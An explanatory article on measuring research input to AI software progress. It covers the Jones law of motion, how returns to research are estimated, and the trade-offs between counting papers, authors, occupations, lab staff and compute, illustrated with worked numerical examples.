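# Measuring research input to AI software progress

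## What research input is and why it has to be measured

AI software is the algorithms, code, training data and working methods that turn computing power into a capable model. People improve it by thinking of changes, writing code and running trials on large clusters of chips, and AI systems now do part of this work. Research input is the amount of this activity in a given period, whatever form it takes.

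Economists want to measure research input because the pace of progress alone does not show how hard the progress was to achieve. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip roughly every two years, held for nearly half a century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that this doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth per researcher, had fallen by an average of 6.8% a year. For the US economy, the paper estimated that research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

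Data on research input to AI software are poor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies that do the research. Outsiders therefore use proxies for the research they cannot observe, such as the number of papers or employees. These proxies grow at very different rates, so estimates of how much progress a given amount of research produces depend on which proxy is used.

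### Software efficiency

Progress in AI software is usually measured by software efficiency, written A, which rises as the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If a lab needed 30 million chip-hours last year to train a model to a certain exam score, and this year reaches the same score with 10 million hours on the same chips, its software efficiency has tripled.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A this way, as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. In their example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average factor of about 2.5 a year. Growth rates from here on are continuous, meaning the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so doubling every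 year is a rate of 0.69, tripling is 1.10, and the GPT-2 case is 0.94.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies the same idea outside training, to the chess program Stockfish, which needs less computation to reach a given playing strength after each round of improvements.

How fast A grows for AI is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates roughly two to six times a year. Anson Ho's essay for the research institute Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. The estimates vary so much because there is little data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues take models of similar capability, keep each one that used less compute than any before it, and fit a line if at least three remain. Small samples can produce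 absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5^12, or about 240 million times.

Two further doubts about A affect what should count as research. First, Epoch AI argues that much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data, in which case a count of people who invent algorithms leaves out much of the relevant work. Second, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When training runs grow every year, part of the measured rise in A may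 therefore come from the growth in compute, and a calculation that attributes the whole rise to research would then overstate what research contributed.

### The Jones law of motion

To connect research with progress, most of this literature uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency at a given moment, and I is research input at that moment.

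The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate rises when more research is done at the same time. Doubling the research doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ = 0.5. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes values below 1 as "stepping on toes", because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

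The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further gains become as the easy ones run out, which Ord calls "fishing out". If β = 1, the same research yields half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers could make only once: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

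The remaining symbol, θ (theta), is a constant that accounts for the units. Its value changes if I is measured in thousands of people instead of people, but the rest of the model stays the same.

When β is above zero, a fixed amount of research produces ever slower growth. Steady growth then requires research to keep increasing, the pattern Bloom and colleagues found in chips.

### Returns as a ratio of growth rates

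The two exponents combine into a single number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. Doubling research input therefore doubles efficiency if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2. This follows from adding up the law over time, which shows that A^β rises in proportion to the running total of I^λ. If research input were twice as high in every year, A^β would end up about 2^λ times as high once the starting level no longer mattered, so A would end up about 2^(λ/β) = 2^r times as high.

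Estimating λ and β separately is demanding. The law has three unknowns, so even with perfect data it takes measurements of A at four dates or more, and for most kinds of software all that exists is an average growth rate. But if efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A and research input at a steady rate g_I, three lines are enough:

1. Steady growth means that g_A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ stays constant.
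2. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives 0 = −β · g_A + λ · g_I.
3. Rearranging gives r = λ/β = g_A / g_I.

Research input affects the estimate of r because r is the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, divided by the growth rate of research input, g_I. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that g_A = 1.10. If research input doubles every year, g_I = 0.69 and r = 1.58. If research input triples every year, g_I = 1.10 and r = 1, even though the software has improved by the same amount.

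The numerator also matters, since moving from a tripling to a tenfold gain per year multiplies r by 2.1. The shortcut also depends on steady growth. If software progress is speeding up, the zero in line 2 becomes a positive number, and g_A / g_I is below the true r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might have marked such an acceleration. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio the "naive method" and recommend it only for rough estimates.

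People watch the value r = 1 because of a thought experiment, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out. Suppose AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and nothing else limited them. More efficient software would let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency would double research input, which in turn would buy r further doublings. Above 1, progress would feed on itself and accelerate; below 1, it would fade. Estimates from real data fall on both sides of the line. (Ord uses the letter r for another quantity, 1 + λ − β, which happens to cross 1 at the same point.)

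### Levels, flows and prices

Only the growth rate of research input enters the ratio r, so a count can be far from the true level without distorting r. A count that includes one researcher in five every year grows exactly as fast as true input, and the error is absorbed into θ. But r is distorted if the share included changes. If that share rises from 20% to 40% over four years while true input doubles every year, the count grows by a factor of 2.38 a year. With efficiency tripling every year, r then comes out at 1.27 instead of 1.58. Chan and colleagues note that when authors are counted, leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r unless labor in those fields grows at the same rate as in the included ones. This condition is hard to meet in a new field, because narrow counts start from a low base and can grow far faster than broad ones.

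Research input is a flow, an amount per year. Software efficiency is a stock, which carries over from one year to the next and grows as research adds to it. Past research can also be added up into a stock, but that stock need not grow at the same rate as the flow. If a lab keeps 100 researchers for three years, its flow is constant, while its accumulated researcher-years go from 100 to 200 to 300. Under steady exponential growth, the two rates converge. For example, a flow of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 accumulates to 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, and the yearly multiple of the total falls from 3 towards 2. Epoch AI defines r in terms of doublings of cumulative research, so its definition and the ratio of flows can give different numbers for a field where the two growth rates have not yet converged. The distinction also applies to equipment. A company owns a number of chips at a given date, but its research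 input is the chip-hours it uses for research over a year.

Research spending reflects prices as well as the amount of research bought. If a lab's pay bill triples while pay per researcher rises by half, the lab has twice as many researchers. Treating the tripled bill as tripled input would lower an r of 1.58 to 1. Spending growth is price growth plus quantity growth, and only quantity growth belongs in g_I. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by a wage for highly skilled workers, which gives the number of "effective" researchers the money could have hired. Erdil and colleagues warn that this correction can fail if the last researcher hired is less productive than the average one.

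For compute, by contrast, spending understates growth in the quantity used, because the price falls. If spending doubles while the price of a computation falls by a quarter, the quantity grows by a factor of 2.67. Cunningham and colleagues find that no ready-made price index fits AI research, since the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

### The candidate measures

Several counts could serve as I, and each answers a slightly different question:

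- Papers and their authors show how fast the community that publishes its work is growing.
- Employment in AI occupations takes in people who never publish, along with many who do no research.
- Staff numbers at frontier labs, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time, track the people closest to those models.
- Weighting staff by pay is an attempt to count research talent instead of heads.
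- Experiment compute, the computing that goes into trials and failed runs and not into the final training of a released model, measures how much testing researchers can do.
- AI research labor is the part of the work that AI systems do themselves.
- A combined index puts labor and compute together to ask how fast the whole effort grows.
- A research stock adds up the work of past years, on the view that today's software rests on all of it.

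These are not interchangeable, even with perfect data. Bloom and colleagues measured input in money, so their r covers growth in people and equipment together. Chan and colleagues ask what more labor would achieve with compute roughly constant, and they expect a lower r for that reason. Dividing g_A by staff growth alone does not give this lower figure if experiment compute was also growing, because the result then includes gains that the extra compute helped to produce.

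The choice of measure has to rest largely on an argument about whose work ends up in the software, because the data often can't show which measure is best. Erdil and colleagues call it "far too optimistic" to expect to choose the measure that makes the Jones law fit best, since often no candidate fits significantly better than the assumption that research has no effect at all (λ = 0). They also quote Bloom and colleagues on a case those economists left out of their study, the falling price of artificial light. The price series was excellent, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and the economists did not know how to build a research series that captured all the work behind them. AI software has the same difficulty, since language models are built with ideas from image recognition, universities and rival companies.

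## Deciding whose research counts

Any count of research requires deciding whom to include. The count can be as narrow as the people who work on models at a few frontier labs, or as broad as every machine learning researcher or everyone who does research in computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used a narrow count in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, with data on four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Erdil and colleagues used a broader count for computer vision, which included everyone who had published on deep learning in that field.

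Economists have disagreed before about how to measure research. Erdil and colleagues cite a critique by Guzey and colleagues, who argue that Bloom and colleagues' finding of falling research productivity does not hold under other reasonable measures of research, especially for Moore's law.

### The case for a broad count

Research in one field often improves the products of another, which economists call a spillover. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, links that let a signal skip over layers of a neural network. The Transformer uses them, but the idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out work that every current language model depends on. Similarly, the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Neural networks came out of machine learning research,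 and a count of chess programmers doesn't include the people who did that research.

Labs also draw on universities. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) describes several routes: people who move between sectors bring unwritten know-how, both sides use the same programming tools, and companies adopt academic ideas such as adversarial training, which makes models harder to fool. According to earlier studies that *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) cites, universities contribute more of the novel ideas, and companies tend to adopt and refine them.

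Some useful research also needs little enough compute for outsiders to do it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that were used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. That figure covers only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale.

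### The case for a narrow count

Much published machine learning research has no bearing on frontier models. A paper on finding tumours in scans adds to a broad count but probably does nothing for the efficiency of language models. Ho and Whitfill face this problem when they consider adding computer vision papers to their count. Doing so would include the work on residual connections, which language models use, but also a great many papers that never affected a language model.

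Outside ideas may also fail at frontier scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations look good in small trials but disappoint in large ones. Other ideas help only at larger scales. Training a model to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, and became valuable only with much larger ones. If most ideas need a large trial to show whether they help, an outside paper is one candidate among many, and the lab's staff do the work of finding out which ones help.

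There is also a weak statistical argument for using a narrow input. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day on the project's own testing platform, and could reject the hypothesis that this input had no effect on progress (p = 0.004). They could not reject it for the US economy, where the input was a count of all researchers (p = 0.13). But narrowness may not explain the difference, because research and productivity in the US data rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that it is very hard to separate the effect of research from the effect of past progress.

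### Why the narrow count grows faster

Erdil and colleagues' example of chess engines clearly shows the effect of a low base. Someone studying the engines' progress could count either the people who work on the leading engines or all researchers worldwide who work on game-playing programs.

Suppose 1,000 people work on game-playing programs and 10 of them work on the leading chess engines. If 10 more switch to chess from other games, the narrow count of people working on leading chess engines doubles, while the broad count of people working on any game stays at 1,000. Similarly, when a computer vision professor joins OpenAI, the number of lab staff rises but the number of AI researchers doesn't. Part of the growth in lab staff therefore comes from people who were already doing research. Whether their move adds to research input depends on how much more they contribute to frontier models afterward.

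### Giving outside researchers a weight

Between the two extremes, one can count everybody but give outsiders a lower weight:

I = L + w · N

Here L is the number of lab researchers, N is the number of outside researchers, and w is the contribution of one outside researcher relative to one lab researcher. Setting w to 1 gives the broad count, and setting it to 0 gives the narrow one.

As an illustration, take 10,000 outside researchers whose number grows 20% a year and 500 lab researchers whose number doubles every year.

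| Weight on outsiders (w) | Input at the start | Input a year later | Growth in the first year | Growth in the sixth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 13,000 | 24% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 2,200 | 47% | 89% |
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Even a very small weight for outsiders matters, because they outnumber lab staff twenty to one. Giving each outsider one hundredth of the weight of a lab researcher lowers first-year growth from 100% to 87%. The choice of weight matters less as the labs grow, so the rows move closer together by the sixth year. But this also means that weighted input doesn't grow at the steady rate that the shortcut r = g_A / g_I requires.

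Nobody can observe w directly. The share of useful work that outsiders do is easier to think about, because total input grows at the average of the two groups' growth rates, weighted by their shares. If outsiders do half the useful work at the start, input grows by 60%, halfway between 20% and 100%. In this example, a half share corresponds to a w of 0.05. We can therefore learn something about w from evidence on where innovations came from.

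### Where the ideas in current models came from

Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, 29 came from companies and 7 from universities. If useful work in the example above were divided the same way, with companies standing in for the labs, research input would grow by 84% in the first year. The universities' share also seems to have fallen, from 4 of the 10 innovations before 2020 to 3 of the 26 since then.

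These numbers are small, and the catalogue gives a minor speed-up the same weight as the Transformer. It also leaves out closed models, whose developers do not describe their methods, and everything after pretraining. Leaving out closed models probably overstates the importance of outsiders at the most secretive labs.

An innovation from a company also need not come from a frontier lab, let alone the lab that trained the model. Only 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own, and Barnett suspects that even this share is too high, because developers are more likely to cite their own work. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) recorded which innovations had been adopted by each of the ten largest language models with public documentation. Google's innovations were adopted most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. TheKPI is a comparison between companies,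 so it gives no share for universities, but it shows how much competitors took from one another when they still published their research.

Universities look almost irrelevant in counts of finished models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable models from 2025: 87 from industry, 1 from academia, 5 from collaborations between the two and 2 from elsewhere. According to *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), the first advances in deep learning, a decade or more ago, came from universities, but in recent years company teams have produced more of the models with record results.

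But these counts show who trained the models, and a company can train a model using ideas that came from elsewhere. The labels are also coarse. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* presents the same data and explains that a model counts as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each sector, so a team of eight company employees and two professors doesn't qualify. Barnett's catalogue is smaller but more relevant to the question, because it tracks ideas rather than models.

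### How secrecy changes the weight

Labs now publish much less about their methods. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, whereas in 2020 about as many models had open code as withheld code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI finds that companies have since become less transparent. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which covers AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found fewer collaborations between universities and companies than expected.

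Secrecy mainly affects academics, because they cannot read what the labs have found, while lab staff can still read everything that universities publish. Some academics will spend months on problems that a lab has already solved, or improve methods that the labs have dropped. The weight on an outside researcher should therefore fall over time, which changes the growth rate of research input as well as its level. If w falls from 0.1 to 0.08 during the first year of the example, research input grows by 31% instead of 47%.

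Some know-how still spreads. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, to its training compute, release period and developer. Progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 from the first period to the last. Some developers also used compute far more efficiently than others. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. For the smallest models that could reach a modest fixed score, shared and private know-how were about equally important.

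So neither a weight of 0 nor a weight of 1 looks right, but the study isn't enough to determine the value in between. It counts whatever improved everywhere at once as "shared" progress, which could come from publications, staff changing jobs or several labs making the same discovery independently. Mertens and colleagues also treat using another model as a teacher as a developer's private advantage, even if a different company built the teacher. And because they give each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period, their results can't show whether secrecy was widening the gaps between developers.

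### Staff who are hard to place

Even a count limited to frontier labs requires deciding whom to include. Cunningham and colleagues point out that not all employees are researchers, and they would like labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately. For most of the doubtful groups, whether to include them depends on how A is measured.

Infrastructure engineers make training run faster on the same machines. Thirteen of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue do this by carrying out the same mathematics more efficiently. If A is measured in chip-hours, these innovations raise it and the engineers belong in the count. But Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute from model size and the amount of training data. A faster way of doing the same calculation changes neither, so the engineers' work doesn't affect the result, except where it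 freed chips for other people's experiments.

Chip designers should not be counted under either measure. A faster chip gives a lab more computing power but does not reduce the number of operations a model needs, and a comparison in chip-hours has to use the same chip throughout. But some employees of chip companies should be counted. For example, Nvidia's engineers developed a version of tensor parallelism (a way of splitting one model's calculations across many chips), which is in Barnett's catalogue.

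A count of lab employees misses many of the people who prepare training data, because they work for suppliers. Their work can also raise A. Epoch AI notes that one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for training models by trial and error. Evaluation staff belong in the count if researchers use their tests to choose between methods, but not if the tests serve only to decide whether a finished model is safe to release.

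Safety researchers also have to be sorted by what they work on. Training models on human ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make models more useful. Work on keeping weapons instructions out of a model's answers may be equally valuable but have no effect on A.

Chinese companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, compete at the frontier and also supply ideas to everyone else. Rotary position embedding, a method of representing word order, came from a Chinese company, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it. If A follows the most efficient model from any country, the staff of these companies count in full. If A covers only American labs, they count as outsiders whose published work deserves some weight. These companies can also benefit from others' research, since a developer can train its model on the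 outputs of a rival's model, and part of its apparent efficiency then comes from the rival's research.

Rival labs that keep their methods secret may all solve the same problem separately. If two labs with 100 researchers each become five such labs, all working on the same things, the industry's headcount is 2.5 times as high, but no lab does more research than before, and the best model may be hardly any better. The Jones law allows for duplication through a λ below 1, but a fixed λ assumes a stable relation between duplication and headcount. If secrecy increases, the same headcount produces less progress.

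### Matching the input to the output

Whose research should count depends partly on what the estimate is for. In the example with a weight of 0.1, the labs supply 500 of the 1,500 units of research input. If only the labs doubled their research, say by putting AI systems to work on it, total input would rise by a third, rather than doubling as it would if everyone did the same. Applying an estimate of returns for the whole field to the labs alone would therefore overstate what they could achieve by expanding.

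*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats research as a network of sectors that feed one another, instead of drawing a single boundary around the research that counts. This is more realistic, but it replaces one uncertain weight with an uncertain strength for every link between sectors.

A single index of research input must count the people whose work could have changed the measured value of A. If A describes one lab's models, the count starts with that lab's researchers, engineers and data workers, and ideas from elsewhere enter with a weight or as a separate input. If A follows the most efficient model from any developer, the count must include every developer that was trying to build it. A figure averaged over hundreds of models, like the factor of 7.5 that Mertens and colleagues found, requires a broad count because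 small developers trained many of those models. If A covers only pretraining, the count should exclude people who work only on later stages of training, even if they are central to the finished product.

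## Counting papers, authors and people in AI occupations

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so most public estimates of research input start from records kept for other purposes. Libraries and publishers catalogue papers, and governments survey people's occupations. Both kinds of record go back decades, and anyone can repeat a calculation based on them. But the growth rates calculated from them range from a few percent to nearly 100% a year, depending on how one defines the field and what one counts.

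### Building a series from a publication database

Building a publication series takes four steps:

1. Choose a database. Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of papers, authors and institutions.
2. Define the field. OpenAlex gives papers subject labels, which it calls concepts, and the researcher decides which labels a paper must have.
3. Count the papers, or the different people who wrote them, in each year.
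4. Calculate the average growth rate, g_I = ln(I_end / I_start) / T, where T is the number of years between the first count and the last.

Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors in four fields where earlier studies had measured software progress. Computer vision papers had to have both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels. The other three fields needed only one label each: reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error; SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be made true; and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints.

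The growth rates of these author counts can be calculated from two other numbers in the paper, the doubling time of software efficiency and the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every nine months, a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, and the ratio was 1.45. The number of authors therefore grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 / 1.45 = 0.64, or 89% a year. The same division gives the other three rates.

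| Field | Period | Efficiency growth (g_A) | Author growth (g_I) | Authors added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision with deep learning | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 58% |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 9% |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 8% |

Computer vision grew nearly eight times as fast as SAT solving. Much of this growth was real, but the "deep learning" label probably exaggerates it, because vision researchers who switched to neural networks are counted as new authors. Dropping the label would fix this, but the count would then include many people who never worked on neural networks.

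The formula also uses only the first and last years, so a mistake in either changes the result. If OpenAlex had missed half the authors in the first year, the true growth rate would be lower than the measured rate by ln(2) / T. That is 0.07 for the ten years of computer vision, which hardly matters, but 0.17 for the four years of reinforcement learning, which is more than a third of the measured rate. Short series from the early years of a field are therefore especially unreliable.

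Erdil and colleagues say that their results depend on the choice of input. They had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they couldn't test whether a different set of labels would have fitted better.

### Papers or authors

Ho and Whitfill used the same database for language models, selecting papers labeled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". But they counted papers instead of authors. They reasoned that more productive researchers publish more, so a paper count gives them more weight. An author count gives a student with one workshop paper the same weight as a scientist with ten major papers.

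They also use the paper count as a proxy for the whole research effort, including compute, not just labor. This makes some sense, because most papers in the field report experiments, and a team with more chips can run more experiments. Still, Ho and Whitfill consider papers a weak proxy. Many people in AI research spend their time training models, and a paper count does not measure their work directly.

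Papers and authors can grow at different rates, because

unique authors = papers × authors per paper / papers per author.

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year with three authors each, and the average author appears on 1.5 of them. The field then has 200 unique authors. If teams grow to four people and nothing else changes, the number of unique authors rises by a third, to about 267, while the number of papers stays at 100.

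Whether the paper count or the author count is the better measure depends on why papers have more authors. If experiments have become bigger and need more people, the paper count misses the increase in research input. If teams now credit people as authors more readily, the author count overstates the growth in research input. A database can't show which explanation is right, but the two counts can be used to calculate average team size, which shows when the problem exists. When team size is rising quickly, the growth rates of the two counts give a range for growth in research input instead of a single number.

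Author counts also don't measure how many hours each author spends on AI research. A boom attracts doctors and physicists who apply a standard model to their own data, as well as students who publish once and leave. The average author then does less AI research than before, so the author count grows faster than the amount of research. A rising share of authors with only one paper would be a sign of this.

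Totals also depend heavily on how occasional authors are counted. A talent report summarised in VentureBeat's *Element AI CEO* (2019) found 22,400 people with at least one paper at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States alone in 2025, using a dataset that also covers data repositories and new models. Growth over seven years explains some of the difference, but the wider definition probably explains a lot of it too.

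### From authors to a number of researchers

Some models need the level of research input as well as its growth. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, needs a starting figure for annual spending on software research. Its developers began with an estimate by Benaich and Hogarth of around 20,000 unique authors of machine learning papers in 2019. They then assumed that the world now had 50,000 AI researchers and that each earned about $100,000 a year, which comes to $5 billion. (The heading above this calculation gives $10 billion, but the table of parameters agrees with the calculation.)

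The developers describe this as a rough estimate and allow for values five times higher or lower. They set the constant θ so that the assumed spending produces the observed rate of software progress, so an error in the spending level doesn't affect that rate at the start of a simulation. The error matters once spending changes, because an extra $5 billion a year doubles research input if the starting figure is $5 billion but raises it by only half if it is $10 billion.

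These numbers don't make a usable time series, because the first is a count of authors and the second is an assumption about researchers. Going from 20,000 to 50,000 in six years is a growth rate of 0.15 a year, but that rate would mostly reflect the choice of a round number for the assumption.

### Why occupations grow more slowly

Government statistics cover people whether or not they publish. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) measures research labor as the number of people in the United States who work as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists". The data run from 1970 to 2022 and come from IPUMS, a collection of census and survey records. The number grew faster than total US employment, but its growth slowed substantially after 2000. This slower period includes the years when the number of deep learning authors rose fastest.

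The difference is easier to understand if one thinks of AI researchers as a share of the occupation. Their number is the size of the occupation multiplied by the share who work on AI, so the growth rates add up:

growth of AI researchers = growth of the occupation + growth of the AI share.

Suppose an occupation grows at 0.03 a year, while the share of its members who do AI research rises from 0.5% to 2% over six years. The share grows at ln(4) / 6 = 0.23 a year, so the number of AI researchers grows at 0.26 a year, nearly nine times as fast as the occupation. A systems analyst who retrains and starts to publish on language models raises the author count by one without changing the occupational count.

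The two counts also cover different people. Authors live all over the world, and many are students, physicists or professors of medicine whom a US survey would put in another category or leave out. The size of a whole profession also can't change very fast, because people need years to train. Broad counts of skilled labor usually grow by a few percent a year. Erdil and colleagues, for example, report that research input in the entire US economy grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014.

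Douglas and Verstyuk know that their category is much too broad, but argue that this is harmless as long as the number they use is a constant multiple of the number they want. That is correct, but the multiple probably changed. They also assume that a fixed share of computing power goes to AI, yet they give evidence against this, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Computer scientists very likely moved towards AI over the same period. The occupational series is therefore more useful as a lower bound on the growth of AI labor, which grew at least as fast as the occupation unless the AI share of the occupation was falling.

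Job titles that people choose for themselves have the opposite problem. According to VentureBeat, the number of LinkedIn users who described themselves as AI professionals rose by 66% in a year, from 22,000 to more than 36,000, while the number of conference authors rose by 19%. Some of the new AI professionals had presumably updated their profiles without changing their work much. A census category keeps the same definition, and IPUMS sorts people from every year into the 1990 occupations so that users can compare occupations over time.

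### Changes in coverage and labels

A publication count can jump because the database has changed. Element AI's talent report (2019) covered 21 conferences for 2018 but only three for 2017, so the difference between the two editions' totals would mostly reflect the 18 extra conferences.

Gaps in the metadata are harder to notice. In Stanford HAI's count of AI papers, which also uses OpenAlex, the share of papers with no known country rose to 39.3% in 2024. Stanford HAI thinks the rise reflects a change in what the database records. The US share of papers fell by three percentage points that year, but the US share of citations hardly changed, so the fall is probably due more to missing country data than to a change in US research. This gap would not affect a worldwide count, but it would affect a count of US papers or company papers.

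Counts of papers in unrelated fields can help reveal changes in a database's coverage. If the number of papers on linear programming and the number on AI both jump in the same year, the database has probably added a new source. Dividing AI papers by all computer science papers removes some of this error, but the resulting series measures AI's share of papers rather than research input.

Topic labels can distort paper counts even when the coverage stays the same. The counts for Stanford HAI's ten largest topics in 2024 add up to about 529,000, but there were only 258,000 AI papers, so the average paper belongs to at least two topics. Adding up topics therefore counts the same papers more than once. The meaning of a field also changes over time. Stanford HAI sorts papers with a program that recognises around 15,000 topics, including recent ones such as prompt engineering, and a new version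 of such a program can move old papers into or out of AI. Growth rates should therefore come from a single edition that applies the same rules to every year.

The broad count of AI papers grows slowly under a single set of rules. Stanford HAI found about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a growth rate of 0.08 per year. That is about an eighth of the rate for computer vision authors in Erdil and colleagues' data, which cover nearly the same years. Some of the gap comes from counting papers instead of authors, but most probably comes from the narrower field and the "deep learning" label.

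Counting papers at a single conference avoids the need for labels, but the count then depends partly on the share of submissions the organisers accept. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to find the best researchers. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, a growth rate of 0.21 a year. But it also accepted a larger share of submissions, 25.6% instead of 21.6%. Dividing the accepted papers by these shares gives about 6,600 submissions in 2019 and 10,400 in 2022, a growth rate of 0.15 a year. The higher acceptance rate therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the growth in accepted papers.

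Measured growth also depends on the type of venue counted. Conference papers fell from 36.6% of all AI papers in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, so their number grew at only about 0.05 a year, compared with 0.08 for all AI papers. Part of the fall in share may be temporary, since many papers first appear on preprint servers and the database adds the conference later.

### Labs that stop publishing

Publication counts are least reliable as a measure of the research that matters most for frontier models. Companies build nearly all notable models, but they wrote only 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers with known author affiliations. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers published in 2022, but only 6 of the top 100 from 2024. The 2024 list may still change as citations accumulate, but the drop is large and consistent with the labs' growing secrecy about their methods.

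When labs publish a shrinking share of their work, paper counts understate the growth of research as well as its level. Suppose a lab grows from 100 to 400 researchers while the share of its work that it publishes falls from half to an eighth. It publishes as much as before, so a paper count would show no growth in its research, and an estimate of returns based on that count would be too high.

An author count may miss scientists who join secretive labs, because they may stop publishing. One could check for this by counting how many people who published regularly before joining a lab still do. The total number of papers would be a bad test, since universities write most papers and the total might not fall noticeably if a few companies stopped publishing.

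### Papers as a result of research

There is also a disagreement about whether papers are an input at all. Douglas and Verstyuk treat them as an output, together with patents and scores on AI benchmarks. In their model, the number of papers depends on computing power K and labor L:

papers = productivity × K^0.2 × L^0.8.

They find that computing power doubled roughly every two years. In the model, the number of papers grows with computing power raised to the power of 0.2, so this growth alone would double the number of papers every ten years, even with no additional researchers. If the model is right, someone who uses papers to measure labor will mistake some of the growth in compute for growth in the number of people. This is less of a problem for Ho and Whitfill, because they want their proxy to include compute.

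Paper counts can also understate the growth of research input. If new results become harder to find and each paper takes twice as much work as it did ten years ago, research input has grown by 0.07 a year more than the number of papers. The Jones law is supposed to measure how quickly ideas become harder to find, so using a count of ideas as the input removes part of that effect from the data and makes research look more productive than it is.

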